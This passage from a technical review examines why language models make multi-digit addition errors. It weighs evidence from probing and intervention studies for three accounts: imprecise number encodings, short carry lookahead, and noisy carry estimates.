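Levy and Geva's evidence for misreading comes from sums. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers in each of 5,000 problems with totals below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. Levy and Geva argue that a model adding noisy quantities would instead miss by small amounts in either direction.

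Missed carries would produce the same multiples. Seven units digits can add up to as much as 63, so the carry into the tens can be anything from 0 to 6. Carrying 2 instead of 3 makes the answer 10 too small. Levy and Geva give 823 and 633 as typical wrong answers to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833. The units add up to 23, so carrying 1 instead of 2 would give 823, but so would reading one tens digit as 1 too low. A missed carry cannot explain 633, because only 1 is carried into the hundreds and losing it gives 733. To get 633, the model would have to misread a hundreds digit by 2 or make two errors.

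A rough estimate combined with an exact last digit would also produce errors in multiples of 10, though not a concentration at multiples of 100. If the model misreads the operands, the units digit of the sum should be wrong about as often as the others, unless the model encodes units more precisely. Levy and Geva's comparison test gives no sign that it does. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers differing in one digit was larger. It was wrong 6% of the time when the numbers differed in the units, 3% when they differed in the tens and 8% when they differed in the hundreds.

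That test involves no carries, but its errors still don't prove that the model misread the digits, because a model can also fail to use digits that it has encoded well. In Cacioli's experiment, the instruction-tuned Mistral got only 50% of comparisons between ordinary numbers right because its answers depended on which option came first. Its number vectors nevertheless had the same logarithmic layout as Llama's.

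### Number embeddings and addition errors

The circular probes got about 9% of numbers wrong in Llama 3 8B. If the model itself misread that many operands, about 17% of two-operand sums would contain a misread number. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B got only 0.24% of such sums wrong when both operands were below 500. Most of the probes' mistakes must therefore come from the probes' own limits.

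Kadlčík and colleagues built a better probe for number embeddings. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999. Their probe represents each number as a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, learns how a model's embeddings correspond to these waves, and then picks the number that matches best. It was almost perfectly accurate in nearly every model on tokens left out of its training. Its accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so its success depended on structure in the real embeddings. Earlier linear probes had been much less accurate, which had made the embeddings look imprecise.

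Kadlčík and colleagues used the remaining failures to test the encoding account directly, counting how many addition errors involved an operand whose embedding the probe misread.

| Model | Sums wrong | Errors with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.2% |
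| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.0% |

In every model, most errors involved two operands that the probe read correctly. The share of errors involving a misread operand was much higher for OLMo than for Llama, but the probe also misread more of OLMo's embeddings, which would raise that share by chance alone.

For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and of these only 4 was an operand in the addition test. It appears in 0.4% of the possible sums but, on these figures, in 4.6% of the errors, more than 11 times its share. Subtraction shows no such excess, since the misread numbers 4, 977 and 999 appear in about 0.6% of the possible subtractions and in 0.39% of the errors.

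Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern and left the rest of the model unchanged. In additions with one of these numbers as an operand or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is the clearest evidence that an imprecise encoding can cause arithmetic errors, since changing the encoding changed the answers. However, the experiment covered only four tokens in one small model, a scale they call anecdotal, and roughly three quarters of the addition errors remained after the adjustment.

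A probe can misread an embedding that is precise. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings do not follow the wave pattern, yet that model got only 0.05% of sums wrong. The model evidently encodes numbers precisely enough, but in a form that the probe was not designed to read.

In OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B, the same attention heads were active in right and wrong answers, and the models gave their wrong answers a lower probability. Kadlčík and colleagues take this to suggest that right and wrong answers differ in degree rather than in kind. A slightly imprecise operand encoding would produce this pattern, but so would an uncertain carry.

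### Merging and transfer

If most embeddings are precise, imprecise encodings can explain middle-digit errors only if the imprecision arises after the embeddings. It could arise when the model merges separate digits into one representation, as Mistral 7B must do because it reads every digit as a separate token. Levy and Geva's probes recovered all of a number's digits from Mistral's vector at the last digit, with no mistakes on the 200 test numbers in the best layer. The probes did poorly in the earliest layers, before the model had merged the digits. Merging therefore works well for numbers up to 2000.

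Longer operands require more reliable encodings because small error rates add up across digits. Finding no errors in 200 trials is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%. If a model preserved each digit with 99% reliability, about 18% of pairs of ten-digit operands would contain at least one wrong digit.

Researchers know least about transfer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined the last position before the answer while Gemma 2 2B added three-digit numbers. It found that the digits were not clearly separated at layer 15 but formed distinct clusters in a circle at layer 25. That position should hold the result, so the late clusters may represent digits of the answer and reveal little about how accurately the operands were transferred. Testing transfer would require decoding the operands at that position on problems the model gets wrong. If a probe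 could still recover the operands there, and the model used the same information as the probe, a loss in transfer could not be the cause of the errors.

A number format designed for arithmetic does not guarantee correct answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested BitTokens, which represent each number with a single token, and found that models using them did poorly on tasks that take several steps, such as finding the mean of a list. A model that writes a number in $T$ tokens passes through its $L$ layers $T$ times, and can use the digits it has already written to work out the rest. A model with BitTokens has to finish the whole calculation in $L$ layers, which can be too few even when its input is precise.

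## The case for failed carry propagation

In most of the addition errors that Kadlčík and colleagues examined, a probe could read the operands correctly from their embeddings. The carry-propagation account explains such errors as cases where the model has the right digits, but a carry from further right fails to reach the digit it should change.

### Columns that make, block or pass on a carry

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, express the rule for when a column of a two-number sum produces a carry as a formula. If $r_k$ is the raw sum in column $k$, then

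$$T_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_k \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_k \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } r_k = 9 \end{cases}$$

where 1 means that the column makes a carry, 0 that it blocks any carry that arrives, and $U$ ("uncertain") that it passes on whatever it receives. The units column never receives a carry, so a raw sum of 9 there counts as 0.

The carry into any column is the value of the nearest column to its right that is not $U$. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds and tens both have raw sums of 9, so the leading 1 depends on the carry from the units column, where 5 + 8 = 13. If the second number were 444, the answer would be 999. A model that writes the leftmost digit first needs this information before it writes anything.

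Quirke and colleagues combine two neighbouring values by keeping the left one unless it is $U$, in which case they take the right one. The result is the same however the values are grouped, so a network could process several stretches of a long number at the same time instead of searching from right to left.

When the digits are random, the first column to the right is enough to determine the carry into a given column 90% of the time, and the first two are enough 99% of the time. On average, finding the carry requires checking only 1.1 columns. Engineers have long studied the longer carry chains because they slow down adding machines, and *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) traces this work back to Charles Babbage in the 19th century. A language model could get most digits right using only the nearest columns to the right, so its training may do little to teach it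 to use columns further away.

### A lookahead of one column

Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models predict each carry using only the next column to the right. They tested Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3-8B on sums of two to eleven numbers between 100 and 899, with 5,000 problems for each number of operands. The prompt was the sum followed by an equals sign, either alone or after one solved example.

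Baeumel and colleagues got the idea from probing Mistral and Gemma 2 while the models were writing the hundreds digit of a two-number sum. The probes could read the tens digit of the answer much better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. The researchers infer that the models ignore the units at this step. However, the units affect the hundreds digit only through whether they add up to 10 or more, and a model could store that fact without storing the units digit of the answer.

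Their rule works as follows. Let $r$ be the raw sum in the next column to the right. The model does not know the carry into that column, but it must lie between 0 and some maximum $c_{\max}$. The carry out of the column is therefore one of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{r}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{r + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

If the two values agree, the model uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random. For 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so both values are 1, and the model correctly begins its answer with 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the values are 0 and 1, and the model begins with 3 half the time.

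Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on five sets of 100 two-number sums. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| What happens in the sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | One-column rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| The units make a carry and the tens block it | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
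| The tens make a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| The tens add up to 9 and pass on a carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| The tens add up to 9 and no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 50% |

Nearly all the errors occurred when the tens digits added up to 9. This is the best evidence for the carry-propagation account in pretrained models, and imprecise encodings do not easily explain it. If the models often misread hundreds digits, they would make errors in every row. If they often misread tens digits by one, they would also make errors when the tens digits add up to 8 or 10.

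The results also show that the models do not follow the rule strictly. A model with no information about the units digits could not tell the sums in the last two rows apart, except through accidental differences between the two sets, so its accuracies there would add up to about 100%. A model that always carried would score 100% and 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 50% and 50%. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B did well on the sums with a carry because it tends to carry when unsure, but if it had relied on that habit alone, it would have got most of the sums in the last row wrong. All three models must be using some information from two columns away, though not reliably.

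Accuracy on ordinary sums supports this conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of hundreds digits right, but they treat every raw sum from 0 to 18 as equally likely. A raw sum of 9 is the most common, occurring in 10% of columns, so the rule should get only about 95% right. Always choosing the more likely carry would raise that to about 96%. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% without a solved example and 99.2% with one. Mistral got 94.0% and 96.2%, close to the accuracy possible from one column.

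In a separate experiment, Baeumel and colleagues showed that Gemma-2-9B uses the tens column when it computes the hundreds digit. They replaced the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit during 347 + 231 with the same neurons' activity during 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 such pairs, the probability that the model raised the hundreds digit by one (from 5 to 6 in this example) rose by 48.8 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether the units column also affects the hundreds digit.

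One wrong carry can lead to more than one wrong digit, because an error in the hundreds digit can make the tens digit wrong too. Baeumel and colleagues report that after wrongly starting the answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, models tended to write 391 instead of 301. They suggest that the model chooses later digits to bring the answer closer to the right size. Similarly, when a model wrongly started the answer to 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tended to write 400.

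### Llama and longer tokens

Llama-3-8B got every hundreds digit right in both sets where the tens digits added up to 9. It writes all three digits as a single token, and the one-column limit evidently does not apply within a token.

Baeumel and colleagues moved to six-digit numbers to test carries between tokens. Llama writes these answers as two tokens, so any carry from the hundreds to the thousands has to cross from the second token to the first. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% when the hundreds produced a carry, and 48% when the hundreds passed on a carry from the tens.

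The drop to 48% fits the one-column rule, but even without any carries, the model got each digit right only 70% to 79% of the time. The experiment also had no set in which the hundreds added up to 9 and no carry arrived from the tens, so the result can't distinguish a model that ignores the tens from one that carries too rarely.

### Why more operands cause more failures

When a model adds more numbers, larger carries become possible and more raw sums leave the next carry uncertain. With $k$ operands and $k$ no greater than 10, the largest carry is $k-1$. A column's outgoing carry is uncertain whenever its raw sum ends in one of the $k-1$ highest digits. For two operands that is only 9, but for four it is 7, 8 or 9. The sum of several random digits is equally likely to end in any digit, so the share of uncertain columns is

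$$\frac{k-1}{10}.$$

Baeumel and colleagues give the example 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 = 808. The tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units could be anything from 0 to 3, so the tens could total 9 to 12. A model that ignores the units has to choose between 708 and 808. The units add up to 18, which gives a carry of 1, so the right answer is 808.

A random choice is a poor way to resolve this uncertainty. Four random units digits add up to 10 or more 93% of the time, so a model that saw a 9 in the tens and always assumed a carry would nearly always be right. A raw sum ending in 7 is almost as easy, since it produces an extra carry only if the units send a 3, which happens 2% of the time. Only a raw sum ending in 8 is hard to guess, because the units send at least 2 in 40% of cases. A model that looked one column to the right and always chose the likelier carry would get the hundreds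 digit wrong in

$$0.1 \times (0.07 + 0.40 + 0.02) \approx 5\%$$

of four-number sums, compared with 15% for a model that guessed at random. The steep decline that Baeumel and colleagues predict depends on random guessing as well as a short lookahead. The table compares these predictions with Mistral's accuracy without a solved example, from the first version of their study.

| Number of operands | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
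|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, as Baeumel and colleagues calculate it | 97.4% | 87.8% | 77.3% | 66.4% |
| Rule, with random digits | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| One column, choosing the likelier carry | 95.5% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B, hundreds digit | 94.6% | 79.2% | 64.3% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B, units digit | 95.4% | 64.0% | 32.9% | 15.7% |

Baeumel and colleagues treat the rule as an upper limit on accuracy, and Mistral's hundreds digits stay below it. But its units digits got worse even faster, and no carry enters the units column, so Mistral must have had trouble adding the digits within a single column or reading them in the first place. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not fully explain the low accuracy with eight or more operands, and suggest that the models may have seen few such sums in training. But errors unrelated to carrying were already common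 in the units digits with four operands.

With four operands, Llama-3-8B got 95.9% of units digits, 63.5% of tens digits and 91.7% of hundreds digits right. The only carry into the tens column comes from the units, so a reliable lookahead of one column would have been enough. Llama may have failed to pass on even this carry, or it may have misread one of the four tens digits, which would fit Levy and Geva's encoding account.

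### How many errors a short lookahead can cause

The 5% error rate calculated earlier for interior digits applies to a model that uses only the next column to the right to predict the carry and treats a raw sum of 9 there as producing none. If the model used the next two columns, the rate would be about 0.5%, because both have raw sums of 9 in 1% of cases and a carry passes through both in half of those.

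Errors add up over a whole answer. If the model gets an answer wrong whenever a carry comes from beyond its lookahead, and makes no other errors, its accuracy on random sums is:

| Columns the model looks at to the right | Wrong interior digits | 5-digit sums completely right | 20-digit sums completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% | 82.6% | 40% |
| 2 | about 0.5% | 98.7% | 92% |
| 3 | about 0.05% | 99.9% | 99% |

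A model that looks ahead only one column could thus get most long sums wrong even though about 95% of its digits were right. Longer carry chains are too rare to cause that many failures on their own, so if a model that can look two columns to the right still gets half of its 20-digit sums wrong, most of its errors must have another cause. A 5% error rate also could not explain the accuracy of about 10% that Deng and colleagues found in the middle of products, although products involve much larger carries.

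Some models look further ahead than one column. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 added 100 pairs of five-digit numbers and got every sum right. With a lookahead of one column, it would have missed about 17. However, the prompt did not forbid GPT-4 from writing out its working, and GPT-4 also has the advantage of three-digit tokens.

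### Transformers trained to add

Training small transformers on arithmetic gives researchers more control over what the models learn from. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence linking such models' errors to carries in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. They trained models on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. One model got 57% of 20-digit sums right, and almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row.

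This finding is weaker than it sounds, because about 98.5% of random 20-digit sums contain two carries in a row. Two consecutive carries also need not form a carry chain, since each column can produce its own. Jelassi and colleagues found that additional carries, or longer runs of them, had no further effect. Errors were also concentrated in the two highest digits of the answer, whereas a short lookahead should affect all interior digits about equally. Their models produced every digit at once, so they did not have to write the answer from the left. The difficulty may have been the unfamiliar length of the numbers. They found that models with one common way of marking token positions failed on longer numbers even when the task involved no carries.

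A one-layer model from earlier work by Quirke and Barez provides a clearer example. Their *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) divides addition into small tasks such as adding two digits, detecting a carry and detecting a raw sum of 9. Quirke and colleagues report that this model got 99% of sums right but answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. It carried correctly from the units to the tens, but failed to pass the carry on to the hundreds and thousands. The tens digit, 0, is right, and the 9 is the sum of the hundreds digits without the carry, so nothing in the answer suggests that the model misread an operand.

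Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 models with two to four layers and added extra examples of long carry chains to the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems, and the successful addition models could solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, where a carry crosses nine columns. Transformers can therefore pass carries across many columns while writing the answer from the left. The extra examples probably explain much of the improvement, since in random five-digit sums a carry passes through three or more columns in a row only about once in a thousand problems. But the successful models also had more layers than the model that failed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the training data.

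Inside the accurate addition models, sums fell into three clusters according to whether a column made, blocked or passed on a carry. The models computed early whether each column made a carry, but combined this information across columns only when they were about to write the digit that needed it. Kruthoff's *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024) found a similar order in two-layer models, where the first layer mostly added the digits in each column and the second identified where a carry was due and added it. The paper reports only suggestive evidence for the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues point out that the two pathways Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition work differently.

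Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of subtasks to study how a one-layer model learns to add five-digit numbers. They divided the training sums into three groups: those with no incoming carry, those that use a carry from the column on the right, and those that also pass a carry further on. The model learned the units digit fastest, and its errors fluctuated much more on the third group than on the other two. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention heads, the units within a layer that gather information from other positions. Each head concentrated on only three neighbouring columns, too few for a long chain of carries.

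The number of heads had a large effect on accuracy:

| Attention heads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit sums completely right | 89.1% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

The figures for two and three heads match the accuracy of perfect adders that look two and three columns to the right, respectively. Each extra head may have let the model look one column further. But the match could be a coincidence, because the model with one head did better than a perfect adder that looks one column to the right, and Qiu and colleagues did not report errors by the length of the carry chain.

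Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found more direct evidence that different heads handle different distances. A few attention heads in the middle layers controlled the carries, and each handled carries of a different length. No head processed the whole sum, and Wang and colleagues say this is why the model struggled with long numbers. On this view, how far a carry can travel depends on which heads a model developed in training, so the limit need not be one column in every model.

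## A third account, in which the carry is estimated with noise

Under the lookahead rule, a model either works out a carry as a whole number or guesses it. Wen and colleagues presented the noisy-carry account at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In this account, the model estimates the carry and rounds it down to a whole number, so 0.98 becomes 0 and 1.02 becomes 1. Small errors in the estimate can change the carry only if the true value is close to a whole number.

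Wen and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, which added three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every vector they analysed came from a position where all the earlier digits were right, and no error was caused by an earlier one. Most of the analysis concerns the fifth digit from the left. In random sums of three numbers, a carry of 1 is about four times as common as either 0 or 2, so they chose the problems to make all three carries equally common at that digit.

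### The carry before rounding

The *carry potential* of a column is the total of everything to its right, divided by the column's place value. With $r_k$ again as the raw sum in column $k$, it is

$$\Phi_k = \frac{r_{k-1}}{10} + \frac{r_{k-2}}{100} + \dots + \frac{r_0}{10^k}, \qquad c_k = \lfloor \Phi_k \rfloor.$$

The true carry into a column is the whole part of that column's carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential of the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

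The part after the decimal point, 0.51, matches the last two digits of the answer, and this always happens. The parts of the operands to the right of the hundreds are 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151. The 1 goes into the hundreds column as the carry, and the 51 stays behind as the tens and units of the answer. In general, the fractional part $d$ of the carry potential consists of the answer digits still to come:

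$$d = 0.s_{k-1}s_{k-2}\dots s_0.$$

So the correct answer shows how close each carry was to being different. If $d$ is just below 1, the remaining digits begin with 9 and the column narrowly missed a larger carry, while if $d$ is just above 0, they begin with 0 and the column barely got the carry it has.

### Noise and the error formula

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate equals the true carry potential plus noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model rounds the noisy estimate down. It carries one too few if the noise takes the estimate below the whole number under the true value, and one too many if the noise takes it up to the next whole number. The probability of an error is

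$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the value they later fitted to Qwen3-4B, the formula gives these risks:

| Remaining digits of the answer | $d$ | Risk of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 00… | 0.00 | 50% |
| 02… | 0.02 | 34% |
| 05… | 0.05 | 16% |
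| 10… | 0.10 | 2% |
| 50… | 0.50 | practically none |
| 90… | 0.90 | 2% |
| 95… | 0.95 | 16% |
| 98… | 0.98 | 34% |

The risk is highest where the carry potential is a whole number, drops steeply on either side, and stays low and flat in between. If every value of $d$ is equally likely, the average risk per digit is about $0.8\sigma$, or 4% at $\sigma = 0.05$. At that noise level, 98% of the errors come immediately before a 0 or a 9 in the correct answer. The errors spread out as noise increases, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ only about 42% of them come before a 0 or a 9, compared with 20% if errors were unrelated to the next digit.

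The normal distribution describes how the estimate varies from one sum to another. Like the imprecision of an encoding, this noise is not random. Wen and colleagues suggest that it arises because the model spreads its attention over a long prompt and packs many quantities into one vector, but they did not test either cause.

### A worked example

The operands in the example that Wen and colleagues print have twelve digits, although they describe the dataset as ten-digit sums:

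651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060

Qwen3-4B wrote 1315289000060. The first six digits are right, but the seventh is 9 instead of 8. The remaining digits should be 899060, so $d$ is 0.899. The last six digits of the three operands add up to that same number, which is less than a million, so the correct carry is 0. For the model to carry 1, its estimate of the carry potential had to be too high by at least 0.101, or about two standard deviations. By the formula, the probability of that is about 2%, so such errors should still occur regularly in 10,000 long sums.

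The same mistake is harder to explain as a failed carry. The next column to the right contains 6, 0 and 1, which add up to 7. It can receive a carry of at most 2, so its total can't exceed 9 and it can't produce a carry. A model that looked only one column ahead would have had all the information it needed. Misreading one of those three digits as one too high would not explain the error either, since the last six digits of the operands would then add up to 999,060, still short of a million. The model would have to misread a digit by two or make two mistakes.

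Most errors distinguish the accounts less clearly than this one. If the noise formula is right and $\sigma$ is 0.05, about 92% of wrong carries in sums of three numbers occur where the next column's raw sum ends in 8 or 9, which is exactly where a one-column lookahead leaves the carry uncertain.

### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Wen and colleagues grouped digits by carry potential and measured how often the model was off by one in each group. The error rate peaked at carry potentials near 1 and 2 and was lowest halfway between them. The best-fitting curve had $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and accounted for 80% of the variation in error rate between groups ($R^2 = 0.80$). The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

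Two other models gave similar curves, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7. The fitted noise was 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers and 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit numbers. The pattern also appeared in a partly trained version of one of Quirke and colleagues' small addition models. In large commercial models, the close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues found fall in the same places, but Bolton and colleagues report that for products the formula fits worse than a flat line.

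At the fifth digit, 657 of Qwen3-4B's 705 errors (93%) were off by one, compared with about 22% expected if the wrong digits were random. Either a wrong carry or a misread operand digit could cause an off-by-one error.

The fitted noise can also be used to estimate what fraction of complete answers should be right. A sum of three ten-digit numbers involves ten carries. If each goes wrong independently 4% of the time, about two thirds of the answers should be completely right. The table compares such estimates with the accuracies that Wen and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper, a comparison they do not make themselves.

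| Model | Digits per operand | Fitted noise | Correct answers implied by the noise | Correct answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.05 | 67% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 0.07 | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.05 | 61% | 56% |

The noise explains nearly all of Qwen3-8B's failures but leaves many of the smaller models' failures unexplained. Some of the unexplained errors may be at the ends of the answer, where the formula doesn't apply. In Qwen3-4B, larger mistakes can't account for the rest if they are as rare at other digits as they are at the fifth. The formula therefore seems better at predicting where errors occur than how many there are.

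### Noise as a soft limit on lookahead

The noisy-carry account can also explain a result that the one-column rule cannot. When the tens digits of a two-number sum add up to 9, a model that ignores the units should have accuracies on sums with and without a carry that total about 100%. For all three models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, the total was well above 100%.

In the carry potential, each column has a tenth of the weight of the column to its left, so the units digits only weakly affect the estimate for the hundreds digit. In 147 + 255 = 402, the last two digits of the operands add up to 102, so the carry potential is 1.02, and with $\sigma = 0.05$ the model would miss the carry 34% of the time. If the units digits were 7 and 8, the carry potential would be 1.05 and the risk would drop to 16%. Averaging over all possible units digits gives the first column of figures below. Neither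 paper includes this calculation, which combines the formula with Baeumel and colleagues' data.

| Tens digits add up to 9 | Noise formula | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carry arrives from the units | 68% | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| No carry arrives | 76% | 75% | 71% | 80% |

For the other three kinds of sum, the formula predicts 97% to 100% accuracy, and the models scored 96% to 100%. The near-perfect match with Gemma-2-2B is partly luck, since the noise level comes from a different model adding three longer numbers. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B did better when a carry arrived, but the formula predicts the opposite, so their carry estimates would have to be slightly too high on average. Still, any moderate amount of noise gives two accuracies that add up to more than 100%, as all three models' accuracies do.

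On this view, a model doesn't look ahead a fixed number of columns. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a change of one in the next column's raw sum moves the carry potential by two standard deviations, a change two columns away moves it by a fifth of one, and anything further away hardly matters. Long carry chains are difficult because the two possible carry potentials, such as 0.999 and 1.000, are almost the same.

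### What the final layer contains

The vectors in Qwen3-4B's last layer form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, Wen and colleagues found three smaller groups that correspond to true carries of 0, 1 and 2. They then traced additions with the same raw sum from cluster to cluster. If the raw sum ends in 3, for example, the model should write 3, 4 or 5 depending on the carry, and the vectors form a path through those three clusters. The vectors for wrong answers lie mostly in the gaps along such paths, between the clusters for the correct digit and its neighbour.

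Position along a path changes smoothly with the carry potential. To check that their method of plotting the vectors in two dimensions had not created this pattern, Wen and colleagues measured distances among the original 2,560-dimensional vectors and found the same ordering. They conclude that the model represents the carry potential itself. However, a carry potential of 1.51 is a carry of 1 followed by the next two digits of the answer, so a vector that contained a whole-number carry and some preparation for the next digit could show the same ordering.

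They also trained probes on the last layer at the fifth digit:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model is right | 82.4% |

The probes recover the raw sum almost perfectly, as the noisy-carry account requires. They recover the carry more accurately as a whole number than by estimating the potential and rounding it. This gives no particular support for a continuous representation, but it doesn't rule one out, because a probe's own small errors can change the rounded result when the potential is near a whole number. Wen and colleagues rebalanced the data separately for each quantity, so small differences between rows may come from the data.

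Probes at every layer of Qwen3-4B found little information about the current digit before layer 24, where the raw sum, the correct digit and the digit the model would write all became readable. The carry signal fluctuated more in the middle layers but also settled around layer 24. Readability rose most sharply in the attention outputs, and the MLP outputs mostly followed. Converting the vectors directly into output tokens did not work until layer 30, so for about six layers the digit was present in a form that did not yet match the model's vocabulary.

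The probes revealed no layer that contains an estimate of the carry potential but not yet the digit. We might expect such a layer if the model first estimates the carry potential and then rounds it. But the error in predicting the carry potential dropped at layer 24, together with all the other probe errors, so estimating and rounding either happen within one layer or are not separate steps.

### Pushing a vector from one digit to the next

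To test whether the carry direction has a causal effect, Wen and colleagues changed the last layer's vectors on one of these paths. Using sums with a raw sum ending in 3, they computed the average vector for cases where the model correctly writes 4 after a carry of 1, and the average for cases where it correctly writes 5 after a carry of 2. They then moved individual vectors along the line between the two averages, in either direction.

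| Sum | Carry potential | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| Wrong 5, should be 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| Wrong 4, should be 5 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| Correct 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |

The two wrong answers changed with a smaller push than the two right ones, as the account predicts, but this is weak causal evidence. After the last layer, the model only has to convert the vector into a token. The line runs from vectors that produce a 4 to vectors that produce a 5, so pushing along it should change a 4 into a 5 whether or not the line has anything to do with carrying. A digit the model barely preferred should also need a smaller push to change.

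A useful control would be to push along the line between a 4 and a 5 that both come from adding a carry of 1, to raw sums ending in 3 and 4 respectively. If that worked just as well, the experiment would have shown only that vectors near the output control the output. Wen and colleagues report no such control, and they acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the addition.

### Is the carry the weak part?

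A method for correcting answers provides more direct evidence. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the raw sum and another to estimate the carry potential. They added the two decoded values to get a digit, which replaced the model's digit if it was different. If the estimated potential was within 0.1 of a threshold, the method accepted a digit that fit either carry. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% on individual digits and from 28.1% to 32.4% on complete answers.

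They then removed the tolerance and supplied either the true raw sum or the true carry in place of the decoded value.

| Raw sum | Carry | All digits right | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | Decoded | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Decoded | True | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True | Decoded | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helped more, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. The last two columns weaken that conclusion, because much of the advantage comes from digits the model already had right, which a decoded carry often makes wrong. On the digits the model got wrong, the true carry repaired 69.3% and the true raw sum repaired nearly as many, 65.4%.

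Without the tolerance, the method always writes the decoded raw sum plus the carry. Given the true carry, it corrects a wrong digit only if the probe decoded the raw sum correctly. The 69.3% is therefore the raw-sum probe's accuracy on the model's wrong digits, and the probe decoded the raw sum incorrectly for the other 31%. If all the model's errors came from the carry and the probe were reliable, its error rate on these digits should be close to zero.

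Another test gives a somewhat better result for the noisy-carry account. A larger probe identified the full raw sum, from 0 to 27, at the fifth digit with 89.4% accuracy on data split evenly between right and wrong answers. Even if it made no mistakes on the right answers, it must have been correct on at least about 79% of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues accept that a minority of errors may come from adding a column's digits incorrectly. In their plots these errors are scattered, while the errors with a correctly decoded raw sum lie near the boundary between neighbouring digits. The probe may also have misread some correct raw sums, because vectors in the gaps between clusters are harder to classify.

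### Could blurred digits make the carry noisy?

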